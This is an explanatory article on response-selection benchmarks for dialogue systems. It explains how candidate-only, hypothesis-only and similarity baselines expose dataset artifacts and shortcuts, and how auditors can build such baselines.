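# Candidate-only and similarity baselines as tests for shortcuts in response-selection benchmarks

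## What is a response-selection benchmark, and how can it be solved without following the conversation?

Response selection is the task of picking the right next reply to a conversation from a fixed set of candidates. A response-selection benchmark is a collection of such problems, usually thousands, with known answers. Researchers use it to measure how well a dialogue system, such as a chatbot or a technical-support assistant, follows a conversation. Each problem, or item, consists of a context, which is the conversation so far, and the candidate replies, usually one right and several wrong. The wrong replies are called distractors, or "negatives" in many dialogue papers.

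Here is an invented item. Nina writes to Omar, whom she is about to visit, that her flight to Lisbon lands at nine in the evening. Omar answers that the last bus from the airport leaves at half past eight. Nina asks how she can get to the flat, then. The system has to choose Omar's next message from these four:

- (A) "You could take a taxi from the airport to the flat, and I'll leave the key with the neighbour in case I'm asleep."
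- (B) "Yes, I love that film."
- (C) "No, the soup needs salt."
- (D) "Try restarting the printer."

A is right because Nina lands at nine and the bus leaves at half past eight, so she needs another way into town. The benchmark is meant to measure that kind of reasoning. But almost anyone could pick A without working out anything about the bus, and so could a very simple program.

### Why researchers score a choice

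A fixed list of candidates makes marking simple, because a program only has to check whether the system chose the stored answer. Marking a reply that the system writes itself is harder, because most conversations allow many good replies. Omar could suggest a taxi, offer to collect Nina, or tell her to book an earlier flight. The automatic measures of the mid-2010s compared a system's reply with the single reply that a person had actually written. BLEU, which came from machine translation, counts the short word sequences that the two texts share. Lowe, Pow and colleagues (2015) pointed out in *The Ubuntu Dialogue Corpus* that a sensible reply gets a very low BLEU score if it has no words in common with the person's reply, and that human markers take too much time and money.

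Lowe, Serban and colleagues (2016) describe further advantages of response selection in *On the Evaluation of Dialogue Systems with Next Utterance Classification*. The test-maker can adjust the difficulty, people can take the same test for comparison, and a system that has learned to select responses can work directly as a chatbot by choosing replies from a large store of old ones.

Using response selection to evaluate dialogue systems assumes that a system that can write good replies can also recognise them. The evidence for this is modest, and the case for selection has always been more practical than empirical. Sato, Akama and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Dialogue Generation Systems via Response Selection*, trained ten reply-writing systems, had people rate their output on 56 contexts, and compared the human ranking of the systems with the rankings from automatic scores. The simplest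 form of BLEU had a rank correlation of −0.36 with the human ranking, so it tended to rank better systems lower. Selection accuracy reached 0.48 with distractors the researchers had picked and checked, and averaged 0.43 with random ones. Two halves of the human raters agreed with each other at 0.87. With only ten systems to rank, a correlation of 0.48 could easily be luck (p = 0.19).

Large language models have since weakened the practical case too, because one model can now score another's free text. *MultiTurnRoute* (2026), for example, uses a model judge, chosen with the help of 500 sampled replies and a pool of 30 experts, to score every reply from 1 to 10. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Versus Human-Authored Responses in Role-Play Dialogues* (2025) notes that such judges have biases, including a preference for text in their own style.

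Recent benchmarks still use response selection. *Know Me, Respond to Me* (Jiang, Hao and colleagues, 2025) introduced PersonaMem, in which a system reads a long chat history and picks, from four replies, the one that suits the user's current preferences. Scoring checks whether the chosen letter matches the stored one, without a model judge. *Is Complex Agentic Memory Always Needed?* (2026) uses a successor, PersonaMem-v2, with 5,000 questions and measures accuracy by the same letter matching.

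### R@1 and chance accuracy

The usual score is R@1, short for "recall at 1". The system ranks the candidates, and R@1 is the share of items in which the right candidate comes first. When each item has one right candidate, this is the same as accuracy. Some papers also report R@2 or R@5, which count the items in which the right candidate is in the top two or top five.

An R@1 score is hard to interpret without knowing chance accuracy, which is 1/k when one of k candidates is right. Chance is 50% for two candidates, 25% for four, 10% for ten and 1% for a hundred. A system that scores 50% is therefore at chance with two candidates, but does twice as well as chance with four and fifty times as well with a hundred. Chance is higher for R@2 and R@5, at 20% and 50% with ten candidates. Jiang and colleagues report that the strongest models they tried scored about 52% on PersonaMem, where chance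 is 25%.

Every rule that ignores the text, such as "always answer A", has an expected score of 1/k only if the authors shuffle the candidates. If a benchmark always put the right reply first, as in the item above, answering A every time would get full marks, so careful authors randomise the order.

Human scores can also fall well below 100%. Lowe, Serban and colleagues gave people items with one right reply and four random ones, so chance was 20%. On technical-support chats, paid online workers with little or no knowledge of the subject scored 52.9%, a neural network scored 66.2%, and eight volunteers with computer science training scored 83.8%, plus or minus eight points. Unfamiliar jargon explains part of the shortfall, but some random replies also happen to fit the conversation. Sato and colleagues give the example of "I don't know", which often appears as a supposedly wrong candidate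 but could answer many questions.

### The Ubuntu Dialogue Corpus and the sources of distractors

The Ubuntu Dialogue Corpus of 2015 set the pattern for response-selection benchmarks. Lowe, Pow and colleagues built it from the public logs, from 2004 to 2015, of chat rooms where people sought help with Ubuntu, a free operating system. Up to twenty conversations could run through one room at the same time, so they first had to separate them. People answering someone usually typed that person's username first, so the program compared the first word of each message with a dictionary of recent usernames, leaving out names that were also very common English words. From the first message addressed to another user, it searched back up to three minutes for that user's latest message and treated this as the opening question. It then collected what the two went on to say to each other and dropped any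 exchange of fewer than three turns. This produced about 930,000 two-person conversations with 7.1 million messages, averaging just under eight turns each.

To build the test set, the researchers set aside 2% of the conversations and took from each a context of random length and the message that followed it, which is the correct reply. The distractors are messages drawn at random from elsewhere in the test set, one per item in the easier version and nine in the harder. Each context-reply pair is labeled 1 if the reply is the true next message and 0 if it is a random one.

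No person wrote, labelled or checked any of this, which made a benchmark of that size practical but also let errors through. Kummerfeld, Athreya and colleagues (2018), in *A Large-Scale Corpus for Conversation Disentanglement*, marked by hand which message answers which in 77,563 chat messages, nearly all from the main Ubuntu channel, and used them to test the extraction method. Only 20% of the extracted conversations matched a true conversation or its opening stretch. Another 58% lacked messages, 3% contained messages from other conversations, and 19% had both faults. If the message that the right reply answers is missing from the context, a system cannot find that reply by following the conversation and has little but topic and wording to go on. Researchers have kept using the corpus. *Enhancing Dialogue Systems with Discourse-Level Understanding Using Deep Canonical Correlation Analysis*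 (2025) still builds its items from the same triples of context, reply and flag, with random distractors.

The paper that introduced the corpus uses the distractors to control the test's difficulty. It raises the number of false replies from one to nine and proposes, as a next step, choosing false replies that resemble the true one. According to the paper, a model that did well on such items would have to grasp finer shades of meaning than one that "naively picks replies with the most words in common with the context". A simple word-matching scorer of this sort, also tested in the paper, got 41% with ten candidates, four times chance.

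Benchmark designers now take distractors from four sources. The first is random selection from other conversations, as with the soup and the printer in the invented item. The second is retrieval with a search engine. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2016), in *Sequential Matching Network*, used it for the test set of a Chinese corpus called Douban, and three human judges then labelled each retrieved reply as fitting or not. The third is human writers. Cui, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *MuTual*, turned English listening exams for Chinese students into dialogue items and encouraged their writers to copy phrases from the context into the wrong replies (for Nina, something like "Just catch the last bus from the airport to the flat"). The fourth is a generative model. In one of their two methods, Gupta, Tsvetkov and Bigham (2021), in *Synthesizing Adversarial Negative Responses for Robust Response Ranking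 and Evaluation*, blanked out parts of genuine replies and had a language model fill the gaps to suit an unrelated conversation. The source of the distractors largely determines which shortcuts a benchmark leaves open.

### Artifacts and shortcuts

An artifact is a pattern, left in a dataset by the way it was made, that predicts the right answer without being part of the task. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) popularized the term in language research with *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, which found that people asked to write test sentences fall into habits of wording and length that give the answers away. Artifacts are hard to spot by reading because, as Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) observe in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, people go through examples one at a time, while an artifact shows only across the whole dataset, which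 is what a learning algorithm processes.

A shortcut is a way of scoring well that uses an artifact in place of the ability under test. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder or more realistic conditions. In its toy example, a neural network learns to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network classifies new pictures of the same kind well, but it does no better than guessing when the researchers move the shapes, because it learned position instead of shape. The placement of the shapes is an artifact of the data, and the network's use of it is the shortcut. Another network trained on the same pictures might have used shape.

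Nina's item shows two ways to solve a response-selection benchmark without following the conversation. The first is to recognise the right reply from its own wording. Reply A has 23 words, while the others have four or five. One long reply proves nothing, but if right replies were longer than distractors throughout a benchmark, the rule "pick the longest" would score highly even with the conversation hidden. Length is only one such cue. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026), which audits multiple-choice tests of many kinds, describes test-takers who look for the "odd one out" among the choices. In its example, soda is the right answer and also the only drink on the list.

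The right reply can also be recognisable because it shares words with the context. Reply A repeats "airport" and "flat", while the other three share only "the" and "I" with the conversation. Kadlec, Schmid and Kleindienst (2015), in *Improved Deep Learning Baselines for Ubuntu Corpus Dialogs*, motivate word matching on the Ubuntu data by noting that the correct reply tends to share more words with the context than the incorrect ones do. A program that counts shared words uses only the words in the context, so the count stays the same if Omar's and Nina's messages are put in the wrong order. If the last bus left at half past ten, Nina could simply catch it, but reply A would score as highly as before.

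Word overlap is a less clear-cut fault than length, since good replies do tend to stay on the subject. It becomes a shortcut when the correct reply can be picked by subject alone, as it can here, where the wrong candidates are about a film, some soup and a printer.

Researchers can test for each of these weaknesses with little effort. The candidate-only baseline tests whether the correct reply can be identified from the wording of the candidates alone. It is a partial-input baseline, meaning a model that is shown only part of each item, in this case the candidates without the context. The similarity baseline tests whether textual similarity is enough to identify the correct reply. It picks the candidate whose text is closest to the context or, in some versions, to the other candidates.

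## How did hypothesis-only models expose the problem in natural language inference?

The closest ancestor of the candidate-only baseline comes from the Story Cloze test, a benchmark of commonsense reasoning that Mostafazadeh and colleagues introduced in 2016. A system reads the first four sentences of a five-sentence story and chooses between two endings, so chance accuracy is 50%. The stories are not dialogues, but the task has the same form as response selection, with the story as context and the endings as candidates. In one item, John acts silly to impress a girl at work, she tells him to grow up, and he confesses that he wanted her to like him more. The right ending is "The girl found this charming, and gave him a second chance," and the wrong one is "John was happy about being rejected."

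The test's makers had tried to block shortcuts. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, wrote endings for the four sentences. The same worker wrote both endings of a pair, so a system could not identify the right one by recognizing who wrote it. Each ending had to make sense by itself, and other workers rated the finished stories. Nine simple baselines scored roughly at chance, and about a year passed before any published system got above 60%.

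Schwartz, Sap and colleagues (2017), in *The Effect of Different Writing Tasks on Linguistic Style*, built a program that chose the right one of a story's two endings 72.4% of the time without seeing the story. It was a logistic regression, which adds up weighted features of a text and turns the sum into a probability. The features were the ending's length, its four-character sequences, and its sequences of one to five words, with each noun, verb, adjective and adverb replaced by a part-of-speech tag. The official training stories have no wrong endings, so the researchers trained the program on 3,366 endings from the development set, the part of a benchmark meant for tuning. When it judged each ending separately, it was right 64.5% of the time. The best system at the time, which did read the stories, was 2.3 points better at choosing between the two endings. Cai, Tu and Gimpel independently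 got 72.5% from the endings alone the same year.

Using the story improved accuracy surprisingly little. Schwartz and colleagues also trained a language model on about 100,000 complete stories. It scored only 55% when it chose the ending with the higher probability given the story, p(ending | story). They then divided that probability by p(ending), the ending's probability without any story, to stop the model from favouring endings made of common phrases. This raised the score to 67.7%. Adding the language model's probabilities to the style classifier gave 75.2%, a record at the time but only 2.8 points better than the style classifier alone.

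No single cue explains the result. Right endings averaged 8.75 words and wrong ones 8.47, a gap too small to notice while reading. Wrong endings more often began with a name and ended with a common noun, while right endings had more adjectives and more uses of "and". Schwartz and colleagues attribute these differences to people writing differently when they have to produce something incoherent. Instructions to writers may reduce such cues. Writers for COPA, another two-choice test of commonsense, were told to be brief and to avoid names and slang, and the Story Cloze classifier scored 53.2% there. COPA has only 1,000 examples, though, which may account for part of the low score.

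### Three tests without the premise

Two members of that team, Roy Schwartz and Noah Smith, then helped run the same kind of check on natural language inference (NLI), a much larger field at the time. In NLI a system reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and labels the pair entailment if the premise makes the hypothesis true, contradiction if it makes it false, and neutral if it leaves the matter open. The main dataset was the Stanford corpus SNLI, with about 550,000 training pairs. Crowd workers saw a photo caption as the premise and wrote three hypotheses for it, one per label. Its successor MultiNLI used the same method with premises from fiction, letters, telephone calls and other sources.

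A hypothesis without its premise should give no information about the label. For example, a sentence about two boys swimming in the pool entails "Two children are swimming in the pool", while one about two women swimming there contradicts it. A hypothesis-only model, a type of partial-input baseline, tests this by learning to predict labels from hypotheses alone. If hypotheses give no information about the label, the model should do no better than the majority-class baseline, the score for always giving the most common label, which is about a third when the three labels are equally common.

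Gururangan and colleagues used fastText, an off-the-shelf classifier based only on which words and word pairs a text contains. It labelled 67.0% of SNLI's test hypotheses correctly, compared with a majority-class score of 34.3%. It scored 53.9% and 52.3% on MultiNLI's two test sets, where the majority-class scores were 35.4% and 35.2%.

Tsuchiya (2018), in *Performance Impact Caused by Hidden Bias of Training Data*, found much the same with an even simpler model. Naive Bayes, which multiplies the probabilities of the individual words under each label, scored 63.3% on SNLI. On SICK, a smaller dataset also derived from photo captions, it scored 56.7%, exactly the majority-class figure. The two datasets have similar subjects and vocabulary, but rules generated SICK's sentences while people wrote SNLI's hypotheses, so Tsuchiya suspected that the human writing had introduced the cues. The comparison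 is only suggestive, because SICK has 4,500 training pairs, less than a hundredth of SNLI's number, and a classifier trained on so little data could miss weaker cues.

Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) conducted the widest survey in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, training a neural network on only the hypotheses from ten datasets. They grouped the datasets by origin. In "elicited" datasets, people wrote the hypotheses on request. In "judged" datasets, a program produced or paired the sentences and people only labelled them. In "recast" datasets, a program converted data from another language task.

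| Dataset | Origin | Hypothesis-only accuracy (%) | Majority class (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | elicited | 69.0 | 34.3 | 34.7 |
| MultiNLI (development set) | elicited | 55.5 | 35.5 | 20.1 |
| SPR | recast | 86.6 | 65.4 | 21.1 |
| FN+ | recast | 61.1 | 57.5 | 3.6 |
| DPR | recast | 50.0 | 50.0 | 0 |
| SciTail | judged | 66.6 | 60.0 | 6.5 |
| JOCI | judged | 62.6 | 57.3 | 5.4 |
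| ADD-1 | judged | 85.3 | 85.3 | 0 |
| SICK | judged | 56.9 | 56.9 | 0 |
| MPE | judged | 42.4 | 42.4 | 0 |

The model beat the majority class on six of the ten datasets, and on SPR it also beat the best published system, which had scored 80.6%. Human writing therefore cannot be the only source of give-aways, and Poliak and colleagues found no rule that sorts the datasets neatly by origin. The gains on the recast datasets have different explanations. A program created FN+ by swapping single words for supposed paraphrases, and bad swaps left broken sentences such as "That is the way the system creations". Of 50 hypotheses that the model correctly labelled as entailed, 88% were grammatical, compared with 20% of 50 that it correctly labelled as not entailed. SPR covers properties such as whether a participant in an event was sentient. The model had learned that experts are sentient and campaigns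 are not, which is knowledge about the world and arguably not a fault in the data.

The four datasets without a gain may still contain shortcuts, as Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber argued in 2019. For example, Gururangan and colleagues cite an earlier finding by Lai and Hockenmaier that word overlap between the two sentences in each SICK pair is highly predictive of the label. A model given only one sentence cannot measure that overlap.

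### How the labels got into the wording

Workers who have to write three sentences for every caption, quickly and for little money, settle into routines. For entailment, they replaced specific words with vaguer ones, such as "animal" for "dog" or "instrument" for "guitar". For neutral, they added something plausible that the caption did not mention, often a purpose or a reason. For contradiction, the quickest method was to use a negation or say that the person in the picture was asleep.

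Annotators may have picked up some of these habits from the instructions. SNLI's guidelines gave one worked example, with the premise "Two dogs are running through a field." The sample entailment was "There are animals outdoors", the sample neutral hypothesis had puppies running "to catch a stick", and the sample contradiction had the pets on a couch. "Animal" and "outdoors" are among the words most strongly associated with entailment in the finished corpus.

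Gururangan and colleagues found such words with pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often a word and a label occur together with how often they would do so if they were unrelated:

PMI(word, label) = log [ p(word, label) / ( p(word) × p(label) ) ]

The pointwise mutual information (PMI) between a word and a label equals log [ p(label | word) / p(label) ]. Each label covers about a third of SNLI, so a word spread evenly over the labels has a PMI of 0, and a word that occurs with only one label has the maximum, log 3. Rare words can reach the maximum by chance, so the researchers added 100 to every count. This brings the PMI of a word seen five times close to 0 but barely changes that of a word seen ten thousand times.

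Poliak and colleagues used the simpler ratio p(label | word), the share of a word's occurrences that carry a given label. In their SNLI list, "nobody" appeared 52 times, always in a contradiction. "Sleeping" appeared 108 times, 88% of them in contradictions, and "tall" appeared 44 times, 93% of them in neutral hypotheses. In MPE, where the hypothesis-only model gained nothing, few of the top words had a ratio much above 60%.

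Phrases reveal even more about the label. In *HypoNLI*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2020) searched for short patterns, with gaps allowed. In SNLI, hypotheses containing "tall human" are neutral 99.7% of the time, and those containing "in this picture" are entailments 96.4% of the time. A classifier that used only such patterns scored 64.4%, close to fastText. In MultiNLI, the best patterns for entailment reached only about 72%, but "There are no" still indicated contradiction 92.4% of the time, so the broader range of sources weakened the other cues more than negation. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) found the same three routines in SNLI's two-word phrases, with "going to" and "waiting for" as signs of a neutral hypothesis.

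The length of the hypothesis also helped predict the label. The median neutral hypothesis in SNLI has 9 words or punctuation marks, while 60% of entailed ones have 7 or fewer, partly because some workers wrote entailed hypotheses by deleting words from the premise. All the words of the hypothesis occur in the premise for 8.8% of entailed pairs and only 0.2% of the other pairs.

### Easy and hard items

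A dataset can contain give-aways that full-input models don't rely on. To test for reliance, Gururangan and colleagues split each test set into "easy" items, which the hypothesis-only classifier got right, and "hard" items, which it got wrong. They trained three strong NLI models on the complete pairs and scored them on each part. The best, DIIN, scored 86.5% on SNLI as a whole, 93.4% on the easy items and 72.7% on the hard ones. On the first MultiNLI test set, it scored 77.0%, 87.6% and 64.1%.

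Tsuchiya made the same division with Naive Bayes and added a more direct test. Tsuchiya trained two neural networks on complete pairs, then replaced every word of the test premises with a symbol for "unknown word". One network still scored 66.0% on the easy items but fell to 33.7% on the hard ones, so it had learned to label hypotheses without their premises.

The "easy" and "hard" items are less cleanly separated than their names suggest. Suppose that fastText either recognises a cue or guesses evenly among three labels. If it recognises a cue in a share s of the items, its score is s + (1 − s)/3, so a score of 67% implies that s is about 50%. A quarter of the easy items would then be lucky guesses with no cue in them. The hard items include those whose wording points to the wrong label. Gururangan and colleagues warn that if one removes every contradiction containing "no", the word becomes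 a sign of the other two labels. Low scores on hard items may thus reflect misleading cues as well as a lack of understanding. DIIN's 72.7% on the hard items is also far above a third, so the model must have made some use of the premise. Srikanth and Rudinger tested premise use directly in 2022.

The gap between easy and hard items shrank in later models but did not close. Liu and colleagues divided the items more strictly, so that all the known patterns in an easy item agree with its label and all those in a hard item disagree with it. On SNLI, the older network InferSent scored 97.2% on easy items and 58.9% on hard ones, while RoBERTa, a language model pretrained on a large body of text, scored 98.9% and 75.8%.

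### Hypotheses written by language models

Researchers now often use language models instead of crowd workers to write test items, but the models also fall into routines that hint at the label. In *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, Proebsting and Poliak (2024) gave GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B the same instructions as SNLI's crowd workers and had them write new hypotheses for a third of the training captions. A hypothesis-only classifier based on the language model BERT scored 72% on the human hypotheses, 86% on Mistral's, 91% on Llama's and 96% on GPT-4's.

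The labels were sound. In a sample of 300 pairs per source, the researchers agreed with 94.3% of GPT-4's labels and 92.7% of the human ones. But GPT-4's hypotheses were repetitive. It used the phrase "swimming in a pool" in more than 10,000 contradictions, over a fifth of all those it wrote. Its hypotheses also showed the same patterns as the human ones, but more strongly, since a classifier trained on human hypotheses scored 88% on GPT-4's and 72% on other human ones.

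Careful prompting reduces the problem in model-written data. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, had GPT-5.5 and Llama 4 Maverick write hypotheses for recent Wikipedia sentences using two sets of prompts. One set used MultiNLI's instructions and examples, and the other added rules against known cues, such as negation in contradictions. Volunteers checked the labels. A simple hypothesis-only classifier trained on MultiNLI scored 54.3% on MultiNLI, 65.5% on the new items in the same style and 41.9% on those written to avoid known cues.

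They then gave the new items to eight large language models, first intact and then with all the nouns deleted. To compare models of different ability, they computed the share of above-chance performance that each model kept on the damaged text, R = 100 × (s_damaged − c) / (s_intact − c), where s is a score and c is chance. Without nouns, the models kept 50–75% on the MultiNLI-style items and 37–57% on the cue-free ones, and every model kept more on the MultiNLI-style items. Cues evidently still help current models when the text is damaged. With intact text, however, the models scored 93–98% on the cue-free items, so they could draw the inferences without cues. Most items got a label from only one of the fourteen volunteers, and the cue-free hypotheses were longer, so the exact gaps are uncertain.

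Rules in a prompt do not always keep shortcuts out of generated data. Chomphooyod, Ngui and colleagues (2026), in *SEA-NLI*, used GPT-5.2 to write a benchmark about Southeast Asian culture. They forbade simple negation, hedging words and heavy word overlap in entailments, and allowed hypotheses for the same premise to differ in length by at most four words. They then kept only pairs that both a word-counting classifier and an existing NLI model got wrong. If both filters had guessed independently at random, 44% of the pairs would have passed, but only 492 of 23,712, about 2%, passed the first round. Both filters read the premise as well as the hypothesis, and the NLI model may have answered some items by sound inference, so the 98% that failed need not all contain shortcuts.

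### From labels to candidate replies

Researchers can apply almost the same procedure to response selection by training a model on the candidate replies without the context and comparing its score with chance. The explanation also carries over to benchmarks such as MuTual, where people wrote the wrong replies and their writing habits could mark those replies as wrong. This cannot happen with the Ubuntu corpus's random distractors, because they are genuine messages.

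An NLI label means the same thing in every item, so a model can learn that "nobody" goes with contradiction. In response selection, however, the answer is a position in a list, and when the list is shuffled, a label such as "A" has no consistent meaning. A candidate-only model therefore has to learn what right replies look like in general, score each candidate and choose the highest. The majority-class baseline ranged from 34% to 85% across the ten NLI datasets, whereas the baseline in response selection is chance accuracy, 1/k for k candidates.

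A weak cue also becomes more useful when a classifier can compare texts instead of judging each one alone. The Story Cloze classifier's accuracy rose from 64.5% to 72.4% without any new training, only because it could compare two endings. A simple statistical model predicts most of that rise. Suppose the scores of right and wrong endings follow normal distributions with equal variance and means d standard deviations apart. A classifier that judges endings singly is right with probability Φ(d/2), where Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution, and one that picks the higher of two independent scores is right with probability Φ(d/√2). A single-ending accuracy of 64.5% gives d ≈ 0.74, which predicts about 70% for pairs. The remaining two points or so may arise because one person wrote both endings for each story, so quirks of writer and subject cancel out in the comparison.

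Some cues appear only when candidates are compared. A 23-word reply is unremarkable by itself, but it stands out beside three replies of four or five words, as Omar's did. A hypothesis-only model could not use such cues because it received one hypothesis at a time, even though SNLI's workers had written them in threes. A candidate-only baseline that scores each reply in isolation can't use them either.

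## How is a candidate-only baseline built, and how strong must it be?

To build a candidate-only baseline, a researcher can follow the four steps that Feng and colleagues give for partial-input baselines in general:

1. Decide which part of the input to keep. Here it is the list of candidates.
2. Cut every item down to that part, in the training set as well as the test set.
3. Train a new model from scratch on the cut-down training items.
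4. Score it on the cut-down test items.

For Nina's item, this means deleting her exchange with Omar and keeping only the four replies, with reply A marked as right during training. From thousands of such items, the model learns whatever differences in wording separate right replies from wrong ones.

Training "from scratch" here means not reusing a model that has already learned the task with the conversations included. The baseline can still start from a pretrained language model, as Feng and colleagues did with BERT.

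### Keeping the test items new

Splitting the items at random is not enough, because different items can share text. MuTual's 8,860 items come from only 6,371 conversations, so Cui and colleagues put all the items from one conversation into the same split. Otherwise a model could memorise a correct reply in training and see a very similar one in the test. Ohnaka, Onishi and Yoshino (2026), in *Real-time short-response selection for spoken dialogue systems*, split recordings of everyday Japanese conversation more strictly, putting all the sessions contributed by one person into the same training, validation or test set.

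Candidates shared between training and test items also distort the score. With random distractors, the right reply to one conversation appears as a wrong reply to another. If the first item is in the training set and the second in the test set, the model has learned to favour a message that is now wrong, which lowers its score. A stock distractor that recurs across the benchmark raises the score, because the model can memorise that it is wrong. The cleanest remedy is to split the conversations first and then draw distractors within each split. For a finished benchmark, an auditor can link all items that share a conversation or a candidate and keep each linked cluster in the same split.

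Many benchmarks have no training set. The auditor can then train on half of the test set and score the other half, or use k-fold cross-validation (k here is the number of parts, not of candidates). Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, recommend cross-validation for questions about images and videos, where the baseline does not see the images or videos. They divide the test set into five parts, train on four, score the fifth, and repeat until every question has a score from a model that did not train on it. With a seven-billion-parameter language model and 5,130 questions, this took about 36 minutes on one high-end graphics processor. Designers can use the scores for individual questions to find the worst ones.

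In their tests, the effect of grouping varied by benchmark and model. On VSI-Bench, a test of spatial understanding in videos, a random forest (a classifier that combines many decision trees) scored 43.0 with random folds and 38.8 when all questions about one scene stayed in the same fold. Guessing frequent answers scored 34.0, so nearly half of the random forest's apparent gain over guessing came from scenes that the folds shared. On a second benchmark, CV-Bench, grouping lowered the score by only 0.4 points. The language model's gain from training on VSI-Bench fell only from 17.9 points to 17.0 with grouping. Brown and colleagues advise designers to report both figures.

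They also describe a quick way to check hand-made features for leaks, which is to scramble the answers of the held-out items and recompute the features. If any value changes, the features contain the answers.

### The order of the candidates

The auditor should shuffle the candidates so that a model gains nothing by always answering A. Scoring the baseline once on the published order is still worthwhile, because every system evaluated on the benchmark receives the candidates in that order. If the score drops after shuffling, the drop measures how much the baseline gained from position alone.

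Option order causes a second problem with prompted language models. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) note in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* that multiple-choice results can depend on the order of the options. A model that leans towards the first option will do well or badly depending on where the right replies are. To average this out, an auditor can show each item with k candidates k times, rotating the list so that every candidate takes every position once. That takes ten runs for ten candidates, whereas trying every order would take about 3.6 million.

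During training, reshuffling the candidates on every pass keeps the model from memorising positions.

### Three designs under one name

Papers report "context-free" or "choices-only" scores from three procedures. The first is the recipe above, which retrains the model without the context. The second trains the model with the context and deletes it only at test time. Cui and colleagues did this with two RoBERTa models, which still scored 43.7% and 47.7% on MuTual, where chance is 25%. The third asks a language model to pick from the candidates alone, without training it on the benchmark.

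All three can show that candidates leak information, since a model without the context has only the candidates to go on. But a low score from deleting the context at test time or from prompting doesn't rule out leakage, because both methods can miss much of it.

Deleting the context at test time from a model trained on whole items mainly measures how much that model relies on the candidates. This is useful to know about the model, but it is a poor estimate of how well the candidates alone predict the right reply. The model was not trained on items without a context, so its behaviour on them is partly arbitrary. It is also less likely to have learned the cues in the candidates. Suppose right replies in a benchmark are usually longer, but the context already identifies most of them. The training error is then small, and little pushes the model towards using length. A model trained without the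 context can reduce its error only by using cues in the candidates, so it will learn to use length if length helps.

A prompted model can use a general sense of which replies sound right, but it can't learn the dataset's quirks because it isn't trained on the dataset's answers. Chandak and colleagues measured the difference on MMLU-Pro, a set of exam-style questions with ten options each. As in most of the evidence on this point, they hid a question instead of a conversation, but the procedure is the same. Qwen3-4B, a four-billion-parameter language model, picked the right option 23% of the time when prompted with the options alone and 41% after fine-tuning on the options alone.

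Two benchmarks can also score alike when a model is only prompted, yet differ once it is trained. Brown and colleagues gave the language model Qwen2-7B questions about images or videos without the visual input. The probability it assigned to the right option averaged 25.5% on VSI-Bench's multiple-choice questions and 24.2% on MMStar, a benchmark whose makers had already removed questions that language models could answer blind. Training on the other folds added 13.6 points on VSI-Bench and 5.4 on MMStar.

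Sometimes the prompted score is low because the model doesn't follow the answer format. On CV-Bench, many of the untrained model's answers began with a word instead of an option letter. The researchers gave those answers the credit a random guess would earn, and training then appeared to add 13.1 points. Marking them wrong would have raised the gain to about 18.4 points, but the extra points would only have come from the model learning the answer format.

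Prompting does let auditors use a much stronger model than most of them can train. On MMMU, a benchmark of college-level questions about images, GPT-4o correctly answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions without the image. Training Qwen2-7B on the text of the other folds barely helped. Its accuracy rose by 5.4 points, but its average probability for the right option went from 34.2% to 33.6%. GPT-4o's success probably comes from knowledge it already had, which a small model cannot learn from a few hundred questions. An auditor with enough resources should fine-tune one model and also prompt the strongest one available.

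### Scoring candidates separately or together

A candidate-only baseline can choose a response in two ways. A separate scorer computes a score s(r) for each candidate from that candidate's text alone and picks the highest-scoring candidate. A joint scorer reads the whole list of candidates and returns a choice, h(r₁, …, rₖ). Cui and colleagues draw the same distinction for models that also read the context c, writing g(c, rᵢ) for separate scorers and h(c, r₁, r₂, r₃, r₄) for joint scorers.

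Training a separate scorer usually involves some comparison, since the scores pass through a formula that turns them into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(s(rᵢ)) / [exp(s(r₁)) + … + exp(s(rₖ))]

But this formula compares only the numbers, and each number still depends on one text. A separate scorer therefore misses the odd one out, as two invented items show:

- "Take the bus." / "Take the tram." / "Take the ferry." / **"Ask my sister."**
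- "Ask my brother." / "Ask my boss." / "Ask my neighbour." / **"Take the train."**

In both, the right reply (in bold) is the one that opens differently from the rest. A joint scorer can get every such item right by learning to pick the candidate that is unlike the other three. A separate scorer has to rate "Take" replies either above or below "Ask" replies. If it rates them above, it gets the second item right and the first wrong, and if below, the reverse. Using only the openings, it can't score more than 50% on a benchmark with equal numbers of each kind. That is still above the 25% expected by chance, so the auditor would notice a problem but badly underestimate it.

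Some questions in real benchmarks can be answered by picking the odd one out. Chandak and colleagues show a chemistry question from MMLU-Pro in which nine options are numbers in joules per kelvin and the correct one is "0" with no unit. They also cite Turner and Kurzeja, who found that picking the odd one out earned high scores on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. In response, TruthfulQA's creators made a second version with one wrong answer per question instead of several. This removes the cue, since neither of two options can be the odd one out, but the fine-tuned Qwen3-4B still scored 83% on the new version from the answers alone, where chance is 50%.

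A harder variant of MuTual shows when joint scoring helps a model that does read the context. Cui and colleagues replaced one candidate in each item with a stock reply such as "Could you repeat that?", which is right only if it replaced the original right reply. Whether to choose it therefore depends on how good the other three are. Switching from separate to joint scoring raised BERT's score from 51.4% to 58.0% and RoBERTa's from 62.6% to 64.3%. On the original MuTual, the same change raised BERT's score by 1.9 points and lowered RoBERTa's by 2.7.

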